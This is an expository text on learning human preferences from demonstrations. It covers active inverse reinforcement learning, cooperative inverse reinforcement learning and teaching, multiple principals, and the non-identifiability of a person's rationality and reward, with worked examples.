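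Besides giving demonstrations, the human also has to judge every policy the machine proposes. They consider this reasonable, since she only needs to say whether a policy is good enough, and a fault she doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. The second reason seems right for a clumsy route, but not for a machine that skips the car's maintenance, because that harm shows up months later.

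When the human judges single trips instead of whole policies, she has to check each action. She then demonstrates from the state where the machine went wrong, because a trip from the start might never reach it. A single trip is also a noisy sample, so the machine collects a batch of mistakes before it makes a cut. This raises the bound to the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms.

### Learning the reward or learning what to do

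A machine that only needs a good policy for roads it already knows should choose demonstrations that reduce its expected loss, rather than those that give the most information about the reward. Suppose it knows that the commuter prefers the quick route to work, but not whether the difference in reward is 0.5 or 3. For the trip home, it knows that two routes differ in reward by 0.5, but not which one she prefers. The possibilities are equally likely in each case, and $\beta = 1$. A demonstration of the morning trip has an expected gain of 0.13 bits about her reward, and one of the evening trip only 0.04 bits. A machine that maximizes this gain will therefore ask for the morning trip, although it will take the quick route to work whatever it sees. The evening demonstration would cut its expected loss on each trip home from 0.25 to 0.19.

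The morning question becomes worth asking if the quick route might have a toll of 1, because the toll would make her switch routes if her preference is weak but not if it is strong. What the machine should try to learn therefore depends on whether it will work under the same conditions in which it learned.

A machine could choose demonstrations to learn about its total regret, but Bajgar and colleagues found that this can also fail. Suppose one road is worth 0, and two others are worth 50 and −100 in an unknown order. The machine takes the safe road, because each of the others is worth −25 on average. Its regret is 50 whichever order is correct, so a demonstration can't make it more certain of its regret. The machine would therefore never request one, even though it is certainly choosing the wrong road.

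The machine can also ask in the wrong place if it asks where the worst-case loss is largest, as Brown, Cui and Niekum proposed in 2018. Suppose the right turn at one junction earns 2 and the wrong one −2, while at the next junction they earn 10 and −10. The loss from the first junction includes later losses at the second, so with a high enough discount factor it is the larger of the two and the machine asks there. If trips start equally often at each junction and $\gamma = 0.9$, a reliable answer at the first lowers the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while one at the second lowers it to 1.

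Bajgar and colleagues therefore look at single decisions. In their method, PAC-EIG, each alternative to the machine's planned action in each state has one of three labels: no better, better by less than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, or better by at least that much. The method chooses the demonstration with the highest expected information gain about these labels. The threshold is $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ because if no decision loses more than that, the total discounted loss can't exceed $\varepsilon$.

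The aim is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its regret stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as the machine has no such policy, some state must have a probability of at least $\delta/|S|$ that the planned action there is bad. A Boltzmann-rational human would choose differently if it were bad than if it were the best action, so watching her there yields at least a certain amount of information. The machine's initial uncertainty is finite, so the process must end. The expected number of queries is at most

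$$\frac{4\log 3\;|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2}$$

They describe this as the first such guarantee for active learning from a human who makes mistakes. They don't claim it is tight, and it is very loose. In one experiment, on a 10-by-10 grid with five actions and $\beta = 4$, the formula allows about nine trillion queries for $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, but the machine met that standard within 50. The guarantee is more useful as a proof that the method can't get stuck the way the jail rule does than as an estimate of how many queries it needs.

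The machine that needed fifty queries used a variant that weights each decision by its expected frequency. Trips on that grid began in only two cells, so large parts of the grid didn't matter. Plain PAC-EIG did no better on that grid than the 2018 rule or seeking information about the reward. On an 8-by-8 grid where trips could start anywhere, seeking information about the policy worked about as well as seeking it about the reward, and the 2018 rule roughly matched both. These results, averaged over 16 random grids with simulated humans, suggest that focusing on the policy helps mainly when the machine's job takes it through a small part of its environment.

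### Choosing the environment

If the machine will work on roads it hasn't seen, it needs the reward itself, and different environments reveal different parts of it. Villin and colleagues let the machine choose among a fixed set of environments with different transition probabilities. In a warm-up phase, it asks for demonstrations in each environment in turn. It then uses its estimate of the reward to calculate which environment would add the most information in the directions where it has the least, and asks for demonstrations there.

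After $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations each, the loss in the worst of the available environments is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm}$$

up to logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions of the reward that the environments can jointly reveal, and $d_\star$ is $d_U$ adjusted for noise. The number of environments doesn't appear, whereas the matching guarantee for taking turns throughout has that number in place of $d_U$. Adding fifty redundant environments to the list therefore needn't slow an active machine down once the warm-up is over. In an environment outside the set, there is an additional loss from any part of the reward that matters there and that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations cannot reduce it.

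In one set of tests, the machine learned from 100 demonstrations in ten random environments and then planned in 1,000 new ones. The table gives its loss in the worst of the new environments, averaged over 20 runs.

| How the machine chose | Evenly varied environments | Unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| Actively from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Warm-up, then actively | 0.029 | 0.136 |
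| In turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Most of the improvement in the first column comes from seeing more than one environment. Active choice adds a lot only when some environments are nearly redundant and others are unusual, because going through them in turn then wastes demonstrations on the near-duplicates. In a test with 100 mazes, a machine that chose actively from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that went through the mazes in turn did after 100.

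But the guarantee covers only the version with a warm-up, which needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up. Villin and colleagues acknowledge that the warm-up in their theory is conservative, and in the experiments they set it to a third of the budget. For demonstrations of 100 steps, as in their tests, their formula requires a warm-up of more than ten million demonstrations. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a machine with 100 demonstrations, and the evidence for active choice at that scale comes from simulations of small environments with a finite number of states and rewards linear in known features.

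Sometimes the machine must request all its demonstrations in advance, perhaps because the human is available for only one afternoon. A version that plans them all at once stayed competitive in the random environments, but in the mazes it did worse than choosing each demonstration after seeing the previous ones. Much of the benefit in the mazes seems to come from adapting to what the human has already shown.

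Everything so far assumes that the machine knows where each action leads. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies a machine that must learn this by exploring, while an expert names the right action in each state it reaches. In a world of four long paths, the paper's method needed about 10,800 samples to reach a set level of regret, against 17,800 for random exploration. A simpler version that went wherever its uncertainty was greatest needed 24,200. High uncertainty can be slow to reduce, and some of it concerns policies that could not be optimal. On a small grid, the full method needed 48 samples and random exploration needed 45, a difference within the margin of error.

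### What the queries ask of the human

The most informative query can be strange. In the maze experiments, the active rule often chose mazes in which walls blocked all the goals. The simulated human then moved at random, from which the machine could infer that no reachable place was better than another. A real person might look for a hidden door, stand still or ask whether the maze is broken, and the machine would misread any of these responses as a preference about places.

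Even ordinary situations are awkward to label out of context. Bajgar and colleagues point out that driving for a while in a simulator is more natural than labeling unrelated snapshots with the right action. Yet their clearest result, which used fifty queries, came from labels for single states.

The number of demonstrations also doesn't show how long a person has to wait between them. On the 10-by-10 grid, updating the machine's beliefs took about five minutes per query on one processor thread. At that rate, fifty queries would take about four hours, and the person would spend most of that time waiting. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but larger problems would need more computation.

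The reduction in demonstrations depends on the machine's model of the human, because the machine uses that model to decide which questions are still open. Suppose it assumes that the commuter's reliability is $\beta = 3$ when it is really 1. After one snowy morning on the scenic route, it assigns 95% probability to her fearing ice, when the evidence supports only 73%. It will then tend to use its remaining demonstrations on other questions, and may leave a wrong conclusion about snow uncorrected. The PAC guarantee doesn't protect against this, since $1-\delta$ is a probability under the machine's beliefs, which are calculated as if its value of $\beta$ were correct.

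## Does it help if the human teaches instead of just performing?

Active learning relies on the machine to find the gaps in what it has learned. The human may be better placed to fill them. Suppose the commuter can spare only one morning to demonstrate her drive, and knows that the machine will drive her all winter. She could choose a snowy morning. But she has a reason to do this only if she thinks about what the machine will learn, and the methods so far assume that she acts as she would if no machine were observing her.

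### Two flaws in learning by watching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in having a machine watch a person, infer her reward function and act on it. One is that the machine might adopt her reward function as its own, so that if she values coffee, it tries to get coffee for itself. Its designers can prevent this by giving it the fixed objective of maximizing the reward she receives.

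The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes the human does the task efficiently, and efficient performance can be poor teaching. Someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible never shows where she keeps the spare coffee, or what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hot plate. A good teacher would show both, and the pupil might also ask questions, such as what the steam button does.

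Their alternative is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game for two players with these parts:

- a set of world states $S$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, as in an MDP
- a set of actions for the human, $A^H$, and another for the machine, $A^R$
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which depend on both actions
- a set $\Theta$ of possible types, and a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that both players receive
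- a probability distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over starting states and types, which both players know

The starting state and $\theta$ are drawn at random, and only the human sees $\theta$. At every step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The machine's choices can depend on the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, which would reveal $\theta$.

The human teaches when a better-informed machine will get her more reward later, and the machine tries to learn for the same reason. The reward has no separate term for teaching or learning.

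### One planner instead of two players

When each member of a team has private information, general planning algorithms take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem. In CIRL only the human has private information, and she gets all of it at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees what both players see but not $\theta$.

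Before each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the human a rule $\delta$ that assigns an action to every possible type $\theta$. In a game about office supplies, the rule might be to make paperclips if $\theta$ is above one half and staples otherwise. The human then takes the action the rule prescribes for her own $\theta$.

The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the decision-maker cannot fully see. The full state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so there are $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. With 100 world states and 10 types, there are 1,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts. In a general team problem, the hidden state would also include each player's private history, which keeps growing. Theorem 1 of the CIRL paper shows that for any pair of policies, some coordinator policy earns the same total reward,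 so solving the coordinator's problem solves the game.

After the human takes action $a^H$, the coordinator rules out every type for which the rule prescribed something else:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \begin{cases} b(\theta) & \text{if } \delta(\theta) = a^H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The belief $b$ is a sufficient statistic, so the machine can discard the rest of the history once it has computed $b$. Future rewards depend on the current state, on $\theta$ and on what the players do next. The past matters only as evidence about $\theta$, and $b$ already contains that evidence. To compute $b$, the machine needs the human's rule, because the same action is evidence for different types under different rules.

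### When no more evidence can come

Apprenticeship learning is a special case of this game, in which human and machine take turns until the deployment phase begins. By Theorem 2, the machine's best policy during deployment is to maximise the mean reward under its belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive this by extending Ramachandran and Amir's result about posterior means.

The reason is that a policy's value is linear in the rewards. If policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ an expected discounted number of times $x_{sa}$, then its average value over the types is

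$$E_\theta\left[\sum_{s,a} x_{sa}\, R(s,a;\theta)\right] = \sum_{s,a} x_{sa}\, E_\theta\left[R(s,a;\theta)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the policy's value under the mean reward, so the policy with the highest average value across types is also optimal for the mean reward. This step requires $x_{sa}$ to be the same for every type. If the machine could still learn about $\theta$ during deployment, a policy that gathered information and adapted to it might do better. When the reward is linear in $\theta$, the mean reward is the reward at the mean $\theta$.

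### Paperclips and staples

A small game shows what teaching adds. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, and the machine starts with a uniform belief over $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human acts once, making two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then acts once, making 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. There is no discounting.

Suppose first that she gives an expert demonstration, earning as much as she can on her own turn. She makes two paperclips if $\theta$ is above one half and two staples if it is below. She makes one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly one half, when all three choices earn the same.

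If the machine sees two paperclips, its belief becomes uniform between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. It then expects 90 paperclips to be worth 67.5 and 50 of each item to be worth 50, so it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees two staples, it makes 90 staples by the same reasoning. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is one half. Ninety of either item would then be worth only 45, so it makes 50 of each.

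The human can take advantage of that last response. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. If she demonstrates as an expert would, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the machine then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her turn is worth 1 and the machine's is worth 50, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the machine's.

To find where this stops being worthwhile, compare the totals for a human who leans towards staples. Making staples leads to 92 staples between them, worth $92(1-\theta)$, while making one of each leads to 51 of each item, worth 51. The two are equal when

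$$92(1-\theta) = 51, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

For a human who leans towards paperclips, $92\theta = 51$ gives $\theta = \tfrac{51}{92} \approx 0.554$. So her best response is to make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies in $[\tfrac{41}{92}, \tfrac{51}{92}]$.

The machine has no reason to change its responses once it expects this. One of each now means that $\theta$ is in the interval, but its mean is still one half, so 50 of each is still best. Two paperclips now mean that $\theta$ is above $\tfrac{51}{92}$, which makes 90 paperclips look even better. Each player's policy is a best response to the other's, so the pair is an equilibrium.

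The larger of $\theta$ and $1-\theta$ averages 3/4, so an expert demonstration earns $92 \times \tfrac34 = 69$ on average. Teaching raises the total from 46 to 51 at $\theta = \tfrac12$, and this gain of 5 falls steadily to zero at a distance of $\tfrac{5}{92}$ on either side. The average gain is the area of two triangles of height 5 and base $\tfrac{5}{92}$, which is $\tfrac{25}{92}$, or 0.27. If the machine knew $\theta$, it would make 50 of each whenever $\theta$ was between $\tfrac49$ and $\tfrac59$, which would add $\tfrac{5}{18}$, or 0.28.

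| | From the human's turn | From the machine's turn | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine ignores the human | 1.50 | 50.00 | 51.50 |
| Expert demonstration | 1.50 | 67.50 | 69.00 |
| Teaching | 1.49 | 67.78 | 69.27 |
| The machine knows θ | 1.50 | 67.78 | 69.28 |

Teaching adds little, because an expert demonstration already provides all but 0.4% of the total benefit. Teaching captures 98% of that remainder. The improvement matters most to people with nearly balanced preferences, who make up 11% of the types and gain 2.5 on average.

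Theorem 3 generalises from this example. In some apprenticeship games, the human's best response to a machine that expects expert demonstrations is not an expert demonstration. So a machine that acts on this expectation can give the human a reason to violate it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the machine learn, even though these earn less immediate reward.

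The theorem doesn't show that this happens in every game or that the gain is ever large. If the machine's middle option were 45 of each item instead of 50, the interval would shrink to the single point $\theta = \tfrac12$ and expert demonstration would already be optimal. The theorem also doesn't show that people work out their best responses.

### One demonstration on a grid

In a larger test, the human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time, and then the robot acted alone from a random position. The reward was a weighted sum of features, each strongest at a known point and weaker farther away. The robot used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weights from the single demonstration.

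Computing an exact best response was too expensive, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an approximation. They relied on the fact that their machine tries to match feature totals. The teacher works out the feature totals $\phi_\theta$ that the machine would expect to see from someone with her true weights, then picks the path $\tau$ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

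The first term is the reward she collects on the way, and the second penalises paths that would mislead the machine. The number $\eta$ sets the balance between them. In one example with two areas of high reward, the teacher visited both, while the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the machine learned little about the other.

The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random reward vectors, with either 3 or 10 features. Teaching did better on all three measures: the machine's regret, the distance between the learned and true rewards, and the difference between the paths that each reward predicts (p < 0.0001 for each). On the last two, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which suggests that a single path can convey only a limited amount of information about the reward.

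Both the experts and the teachers were simulated, and the teachers knew the machine's features and learning method. A tiny p-value is easy to get from 500 comparisons, and it doesn't show whether a person would find these paths. Still, the machine was designed to learn from a performer and learned more from a teacher, so teaching can help even when the machine isn't designed for it.

A follow-up experiment varied $\beta$, which sets how reliable the machine assumed the human's choices to be. Teaching worked best at an intermediate value, because a teacher can then show how strongly she prefers an option as well as which one she prefers. In the commuter example, at $\beta = 1$, taking the quick route on three mornings out of four implies that it is worth 1.10 more to her than the other route. If that is the true difference for her, she can convey it by choosing that mix on purpose. A machine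 that assumes $\beta = 0$ learns nothing from her choices, and one that assumes perfect choices can learn which route she prefers but not by how much.

### Agreeing on what a demonstration means

An optimal pair of policies is useful only if both players follow it. The paperclip game has another equilibrium in which the meanings are reversed. The human makes two staples when she wants paperclips, and the machine responds with 90 paperclips. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, even though the expected total is only 68.28, less than with an expert demonstration. If the human uses the ordinary convention and the machine uses the reversed one, the total falls to 24.80, less than half what they would get if the machine ignored her.

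Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players with a joint policy is infeasible when one of them is a person. They suggest that such a policy could still help train people to teach, and they leave the problem of reaching a shared convention to later work.

One reply is that ordinary behaviour supplies the convention. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and then the robot will each add one more. Structure A needs both new blocks at the side, while Structure B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

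A person who wants A and ignores the robot puts her block at the side. If she wants B, either place is equally good. So if a robot that expects such a person gives A a prior probability of $b$ and sees a block at the side, it raises the probability to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

Even if the human never makes a mistake, a prior of 0.2 on structure A rises only to one third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also completes B. Whenever the prior on A is below one third, she cannot get structure A.

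Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with one round of best responses:

1. Start with a human who ignores the robot.
2. Work out how a robot would respond if it expected that human, allowing it occasional errors.
3. Work out what a human would do if she expected that robot. If she wants B, she now puts her block on top, because only B needs one there and the robot is less likely to go wrong. If she wants A, she still uses the side.
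4. Let the real robot expect this second human. A block at the side now means A, whatever the prior was.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the resulting convention to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people settle on because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting. They prove that a single round reaches an optimal equilibrium if every goal ends up with its own signal and signalling carries no penalty for the human.

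Those conditions are hard to meet. A human with three actions can signal at most three goals in one step, and $\theta$ is continuous in the paperclip game, so that game doesn't qualify. The certainty in step 4 also assumes that the human never makes a mistake. With a prior of 0.2 and a reliability of 1 for the robot in step 2, a block at the side raises the probability of A to only 31% if the human's own reliability is 1, and to 71% if it is 5.

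In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the machine moves first. It commits to a policy at the start of each episode, such as which doors in a maze it will unlock. The human sees the policy before she responds, so she doesn't have to guess the machine's convention. The machine then learns from her route and can choose different doors next time. This works only if she can take in the machine's whole policy.

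The human and the machine can also develop a convention through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game repeated over $T$ rounds, in which the human's preference may change from round to round. In each round, she acts, the machine responds, and both see the reward. Her algorithm rarely changes its plan, so the machine has time to learn the best response to it.

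Over $T$ rounds, the two players together earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall of order $T^{3/4}$. The shortfall per round is of order $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to machine policies, halving it takes only four times as many.

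These results don't carry over directly to apprenticeship. They assume that the machine observes the reward after every action, which demonstrations don't provide, and that the human follows a prescribed algorithm. A fixed number of demonstrations may also allow too few rounds for a convention to form.

### The cost of computing a solution

Even with a perfectly cooperative human, finding the best pair of policies can take too long. The coordinator has to choose among $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules for the human and $|A^R|$ actions for the machine. If the human and the machine each have three actions and there are six types, there are $3^6 \times 3 = 2{,}187$ combinations at every step, and each additional type triples that number.

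*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids listing the rules. Each plan the algorithm evaluates for the machine already specifies how the machine will respond to each human action. The human knows $\theta$, so the algorithm can compute her best action for each type directly and discard her other options. That leaves only the machine's three actions to compare. The result is still optimal, and the same calculation works for a Boltzmann-rational human.

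They tested this on a cooking task in which a human and a machine prepare one of several recipes, and only the human knows which. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the task with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Adding a third ingredient was a bigger obstacle than adding recipes. It raised the new method's time to about five seconds, and the standard method failed to finish within two hours.

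Real tasks can have far more possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a Minecraft player build a house without being told what it should look like. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Their algorithm trains a neural network to predict rewards and the human's next actions, and uses these predictions to search through possible futures. On houses it had not seen in training, the assistant built 27% of the structure, compared with 7% for the best version of a standard reinforcement learning method, and cut a simulated human's actions from 200 to 158. It also significantly reduced the number of actions real players needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

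This is good evidence that approximate methods can handle very large sets of goals. But Laidlaw and colleagues train the assistant against a fixed model of the human, whose actions depend on the house she wants and the current state of the building. The assistant learns to respond well to her, but she doesn't adjust her actions to what it believes.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible reward in every repeated game, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same. This is a worst-case limit, and particular games can be much easier.

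### Do people teach?

The cooking task also illustrates optimal teaching. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the machine starts by adding the meat. A human who ignores the machine might add bread next in either case, which doesn't let the machine tell which meal she wants. In the CIRL solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting makes no progress on the meal, but the machine can infer that she wants a sandwich, since she would have added tomatoes for soup.

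Malik and colleagues simulated a human and a machine making a dish together, with three ingredients and four recipes, and averaged the results over four models the machine might have of the human. The pair made the right dish 94% of the time when the human taught perfectly, and 91% when she taught with Boltzmann errors. When she only performed, they succeeded 70% of the time without errors and 41% with them, so teaching also made her mistakes less harmful.

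They then ran a pilot study with twelve people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each person cooked with one virtual robot that expected them to teach and another that expected them to just perform the task. Across all tasks, the difference in success was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With five possible recipes, the robot that expected teaching did significantly better. Ten of the twelve people preferred that robot.

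Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This suggests that people may teach without special training. But the researchers had told participants in advance which robot was programmed to expect teaching, and each person tried the five-recipe task only once with each robot. Recipes of a few ingredients are also much easier to signal than a driving style.

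### Several humans with different goals

Everything so far assumes that the human and the machine have the same goal. That assumption can fail when one machine serves several people, because each may do better by misleading it. Suppose two commuters share a car, and the machine matches the average share of quick-route trips in their demonstrations. One wants the quick route on 60% of mornings, and the other demonstrates it on 20%. If the first demonstrates it on 100%, the average is the 60% she wants.

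Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, found the same kind of manipulation in a simulation. Two humans each gave one demonstration on a small grid, and the machine applied maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to both. The second human aimed for twice the feature totals she wanted, minus the totals from the first human's demonstration. An honest demonstration was still best for her when their goals were similar, but when their goals conflicted, the best path the researchers' solver found was misleading.

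They also show that no way of combining demonstrations removes the problem in general. A method is straightforward if every person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. A 1973 theorem of Gibbard's implies that when the demonstrations matter little compared with the machine's later actions, a deterministic method is straightforward only if a single person decides or the machine can choose between only two outcomes. Straightforward randomised methods are only slightly less restricted, because they must be mixtures of two-outcome methods and methods in which one person picks from a set of lotteries.

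The result depends on demonstrations being cheap. If the human lives with the consequences of what she demonstrates, then misleading the machine costs her something. Suppose she gives $T$ demonstrations of a single choice each, her best option is worth $R^*$ to her, and every other option is worth at least $\Delta$ less. If she picks her best option on only a fraction $\gamma_h$ of those occasions, she loses at least $(1-\gamma_h)T\Delta$. If the machine then acts once, she can't gain more than $R^*$ from misleading it. Misleading it to this extent is therefore never worthwhile when

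$$T > \frac{R^*}{(1-\gamma_h)\Delta}$$

For a commuter who values her two routes at 2 and 1, twenty-one demonstrations are enough that misrepresenting her preferences in a tenth of them would leave her worse off. But an apprentice usually acts many times after the learning phase. If the machine will drive for 250 days, the possible gain is 250 times as large, and the same argument requires more than 5,000 demonstrations. People therefore have the strongest reason to mislead when the learning phase is short and the deployment is long.

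Honesty alone wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose three commuters share a car. Two of them value the quick route at 0.51 and the scenic route at 0.49, and the third values them at 0 and 1. The scenic route is worth 1.98 to the group and the quick route 1.02. If all three are honest and never make mistakes, two will always take the quick route and the third never will. No number of demonstrations reveals how little the first two care which route they take, so a machine that follows the majority picks the quick route, and the group loses 0.96 in value every day.

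Fickinger and colleagues propose a machine that carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't made that choice before. She then has to choose options in order of preference, which reveals her whole ranking. But the ranking doesn't show how strongly she prefers one option to the next, so with $M$ options, the best possible total can exceed the machine's by a factor of order $\sqrt{M \log M}$.

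## What if the machine has the wrong model of the human?

Every method so far relies on a rule that connects what a person wants with what she does. The rule might be that she always takes the best action, that she takes better actions more often, or that she takes actions that will teach the machine. If the machine uses the wrong rule, it can infer the wrong preferences even from a perfect record of her behaviour.

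### Three commuters who drive the same way

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term planner for a rule $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. A person is then a pair $(p, R)$, but the machine can observe only her policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Different pairs can produce the same policy, so the machine can't work out the pair from the policy alone, just as it couldn't work out two numbers from their sum.

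Suppose the commuter takes the quick route every morning. At least three kinds of person would do that:

| | Value of quick route | Value of scenic route | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 2 | 1 | Takes the better route | Quick route |
| Minimiser | 1 | 2 | Takes the worse route | Scenic route |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the quick route whatever it is worth | Either |

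Watching the drivers on other roads doesn't help tell them apart. If a toll lowers the quick route's value to the maximiser by 1.5, to 0.5, she switches to the scenic route. A minimiser who enjoys the toll as much as the maximiser dislikes it now values the quick route at 2.5. The scenic route is now the worse one for her, so she switches too. The creature of habit may have a different habit for days with a toll. Cao and colleagues could recover a reward from two environments only because they assumed they knew the planner.

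Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. So observed behaviour can't rule out any reward function without an assumption about the planner.

As a result, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. Under any reward $R$, the machine's regret is the best total reward minus its own. Under the opposite reward, $-R$, the worst policy becomes the best, so the machine's regret is its total under $R$ minus the worst total under $R$. The two regrets add up to the whole range from worst to best, so at least one of them is half of that range or more. In the commuter's case, a machine that always takes the quick route may lose 1 every morning.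 One that tosses a coin loses 0.5 on average whichever route she prefers. No policy has a better worst case, and the machine could toss a coin without ever having watched her.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

The maximiser looks like the natural explanation, and scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. The argument has four steps:

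1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy. A program for the pair is therefore nearly a program for the policy, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a pair. One way is to give a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. Another is to reverse the signs of both, and a third is to combine a reward of zero with a fixed habit.
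3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. A sensible account of a real person is longer, because it also has to separate what she wants from her mistakes. Under the reward of 1 for whatever she does, a driver who missed her turning wanted to miss it.
4. Even if the machine found the sensible pair, reversing the signs of its planner and reward would give the same policy with hardly any added complexity.

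This argument is less rigorous than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on "reasonable" languages, which nobody has managed to define. Small differences in length can also matter. If every extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, ten extra bits for the minus signs would favour the sensible pair over its opposite by about 1,000 to 1. But a command to find the lowest value need not be longer than a command to find the highest. No observation will change the odds between the two pairs, whichever language is used, because both predict the same behaviour.

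### Assumptions from outside the record

As a remedy, Armstrong and Mindermann propose building in "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally. People could not have learned this from behaviour alone, so they must already share such assumptions.

Suppose the machine assumes that everybody dislikes tolls. A toll of 1.5 still makes the maximiser switch to the scenic route. The minimiser keeps taking the quick route, because the toll makes it even worse for her, lowering its value from 1 to −0.5. The machine can now tell them apart by watching one morning with a toll. But the assumption doesn't rule out stranger planners, such as a commuter who avoids tolls but otherwise seeks out unpleasant drives, so the machine also needs some assumption about planners.

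Asking the commuter what she wants doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because her answer is also behaviour, and the machine has to assume that she knows what she wants and answers honestly. Most people would accept that assumption about a commute, though, and her answer would then be enough to determine her preference.

Another reply is that many biases are sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited computing power, so a theory of efficient shortcuts might supply the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this seems extremely difficult in practice. It would also wrongly treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

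The theorem rules out inferring goals from behaviour without assumptions. It is a weaker objection to the methods in use, all of which already assume a planner. The important question for them is how much harm results when that planner is somewhat wrong.

### How far a wrong assumption spreads

A wrong value for the person's reliability, $\beta$, may do little harm. Under Boltzmann choice, the machine infers the difference in value between two routes by dividing the logarithm of the odds by $\beta$. If the commuter's true $\beta$ is 1 and the machine assumes 3, it infers a difference of one third when the true difference is 1, but it still identifies the route she prefers. The error harms her only when the machine weighs this preference against a known cost. With a toll of 0.5 on the quick route, she would still take it, but the machine would choose the other route, leaving her 0.5 worse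 off.

Rare choices have a large effect on estimates of how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A commuter who takes the quick route on 99.9% of mornings has log-odds of 6.9 for choosing it. If petrol stops that aren't in the model send her along the scenic route on one more morning in a hundred, the log-odds drop to 4.5, and the estimated preference falls by about a third.

Errors that repeat are more dangerous, because they can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the commuter prefers the quick route but misses the turning whenever she is tired, on 12 mornings out of 20. The Boltzmann model assumes she takes the better route more often than not, so at $\beta = 1$ the machine reaches odds of $e^4$, or 55 to 1, that she prefers the scenic route. After 200 mornings of the same pattern the odds are $e^{40}$ to 1, so more demonstrations only increase the machine's confidence in the wrong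 conclusion.

### Performer or teacher

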